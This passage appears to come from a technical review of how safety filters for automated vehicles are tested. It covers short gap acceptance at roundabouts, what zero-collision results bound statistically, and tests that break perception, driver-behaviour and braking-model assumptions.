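No simulated vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary, and all reached their destinations. About 90% of the time they saved came before they entered the ring. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle that was 3.89 seconds away, while the policies had the same chance at 1.39 seconds.

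The policies could accept such short gaps because each vehicle had access to the others' positions, speeds and routes, and because the circulating vehicle would brake if necessary. The filter has no right-of-way rule. In one case, a vehicle entered the ring just ahead of a circulating vehicle, which had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 meters per second.

The same entry could be dangerous if a human were driving the car on the ring. At 8.8 meters per second, a car 1.39 seconds away is 12.2 meters from the merge point. Braking at 6 meters per second squared, it needs 6.5 meters to stop if it reacts at once, but 15.3 meters if the driver takes a second to react. No human-driven vehicle shared the road with the filtered ones in this test, so the 14% shorter travel time was measured only in fully connected traffic. Because the replay had no unfiltered version, the filter's effect on travel time can't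 be separated from the effects of the policies and the communication.

### What zero collisions proves

A run of successes puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is often higher than people expect. If each run has an independent probability p of a collision, the probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

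p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Test | Runs without a collision | 95% upper bound per run |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, real car | 9 | 28% |
| Xu and colleagues, backup-based filters | 60 | 4.9% |
| Guan and colleagues, simulation | 100 | 3.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, roundabout periods | 112 | 2.6% |
| Kochdumper and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.15% |

A hundred collision-free runs can distinguish a system from one that crashes in 31% of runs, but not from a moderately good one. The unshielded agent of Kochdumper and colleagues collided in 0.5% of scenarios, and an agent with that failure rate has a 61% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision. To show that collisions occur in fewer than one run in a million, an engineer would need about three million collision-free runs.

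The bounds are also optimistic, because they assume independent runs. Runs that share a policy, a map or a traffic model tend to succeed or fail together, so 2,000 similar scenarios provide less information than 2,000 unrelated ones. Each bound applies only to the kind of traffic tested. A shield that passes 2,000 scenarios with law-abiding drivers may still fail when a driver runs a red light.

Zero collisions means something different when the shield comes with a proof. Xu and colleagues ran simulations that met the assumptions of their theorem, including an exact vehicle model and full cooperation, so a collision would have meant a mistake in the code or the proof. The absence of collisions is good evidence that the filter works as designed. More runs of the same kind would reveal little about roads where the assumptions fail, so the time is better spent testing those assumptions.

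### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

**Perception error.** Guan and colleagues added random noise to the measurements in seven left turns, one for each noise level. At the highest level, the standard deviations for other vehicles were 0.3 meters in position, 0.3 meters per second in speed and 8.4 degrees in heading. Steering and acceleration barely changed up to half that level and became noticeably more erratic beyond it. This test measured how smoothly the car drove, and one turn per level is not enough to estimate a collision rate.

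Heading errors matter more as the horizon grows. If the measured heading of a car at 8 meters per second is off by 8.4 degrees, its predicted position is off by about 0.6 meters after half a second and 2.9 meters after 2.5 seconds. Random noise is a mild error because it partly averages out from one cycle to the next. But a car hidden behind a truck stays hidden for many cycles, and the shield has no constraint for a vehicle missing from its input. The test should therefore also remove a vehicle from the input for a second or two, shift a vehicle's position by a constant amount, and deliver measurements late.

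The engineer can test the shield against an uncooperative driver by varying that driver's behavior to find where collisions begin. For the left turn, the oncoming driver might accelerate at anything from 0 to 5 meters per second squared, react after 0 to 2 seconds, or ignore the signal. The shield has a defect if a collision occurs within the range of behavior it is supposed to handle. If collisions occur only outside that range, the engineer has measured the limit of the guarantee, and someone has to decide whether drivers exceed it too often.

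Published guarantees can be weaker in one direction than another. Wang assumes the worst case for other vehicles' speed but a fixed steering input for a vehicle that merges illegally from the side, and acknowledges that this sideways bound is not formally correct. A test of that shield should therefore include many illegal merges with different steering inputs.

A shield can fail when its model overestimates the car's braking. Suppose the model assumes the car can brake at 6 meters per second squared, but the road is wet and the car can manage only 4. At 10 meters per second, the shield may wait until the car is 8.3 meters from an obstacle before braking fully. The car needs 12.5 meters to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 5.8 meters per second. A simulation that moves the car with the shield's own model can never reveal this collision. The simulator should use a more detailed vehicle model,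 with lower grip, a heavier load and slower brakes in some runs.

Tests on hardware reveal mismatches that nobody thought to simulate. Kochdumper and colleagues ran an agent on their half-meter racing car, and it crashed into an obstacle without the shield but reached its goal with it. However, the obstacle stood still and the car's speed limit was 0.5 meters per second, slower than walking pace.

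A newer approach is to learn the mismatch. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the error in a barrier function's model and correct for it. Their filter also tightens its constraints when several networks' predictions of how well the proposed control will turn out differ widely, and loosens them when the predictions are close. The team reports that, in simulations of intersections without signals, the filter balanced safety and efficiency better than other safe learning methods, including in unusual situations outside the training data. A test of such a filter should record the largest error left after the correction, especially in situations the network was not trained on.
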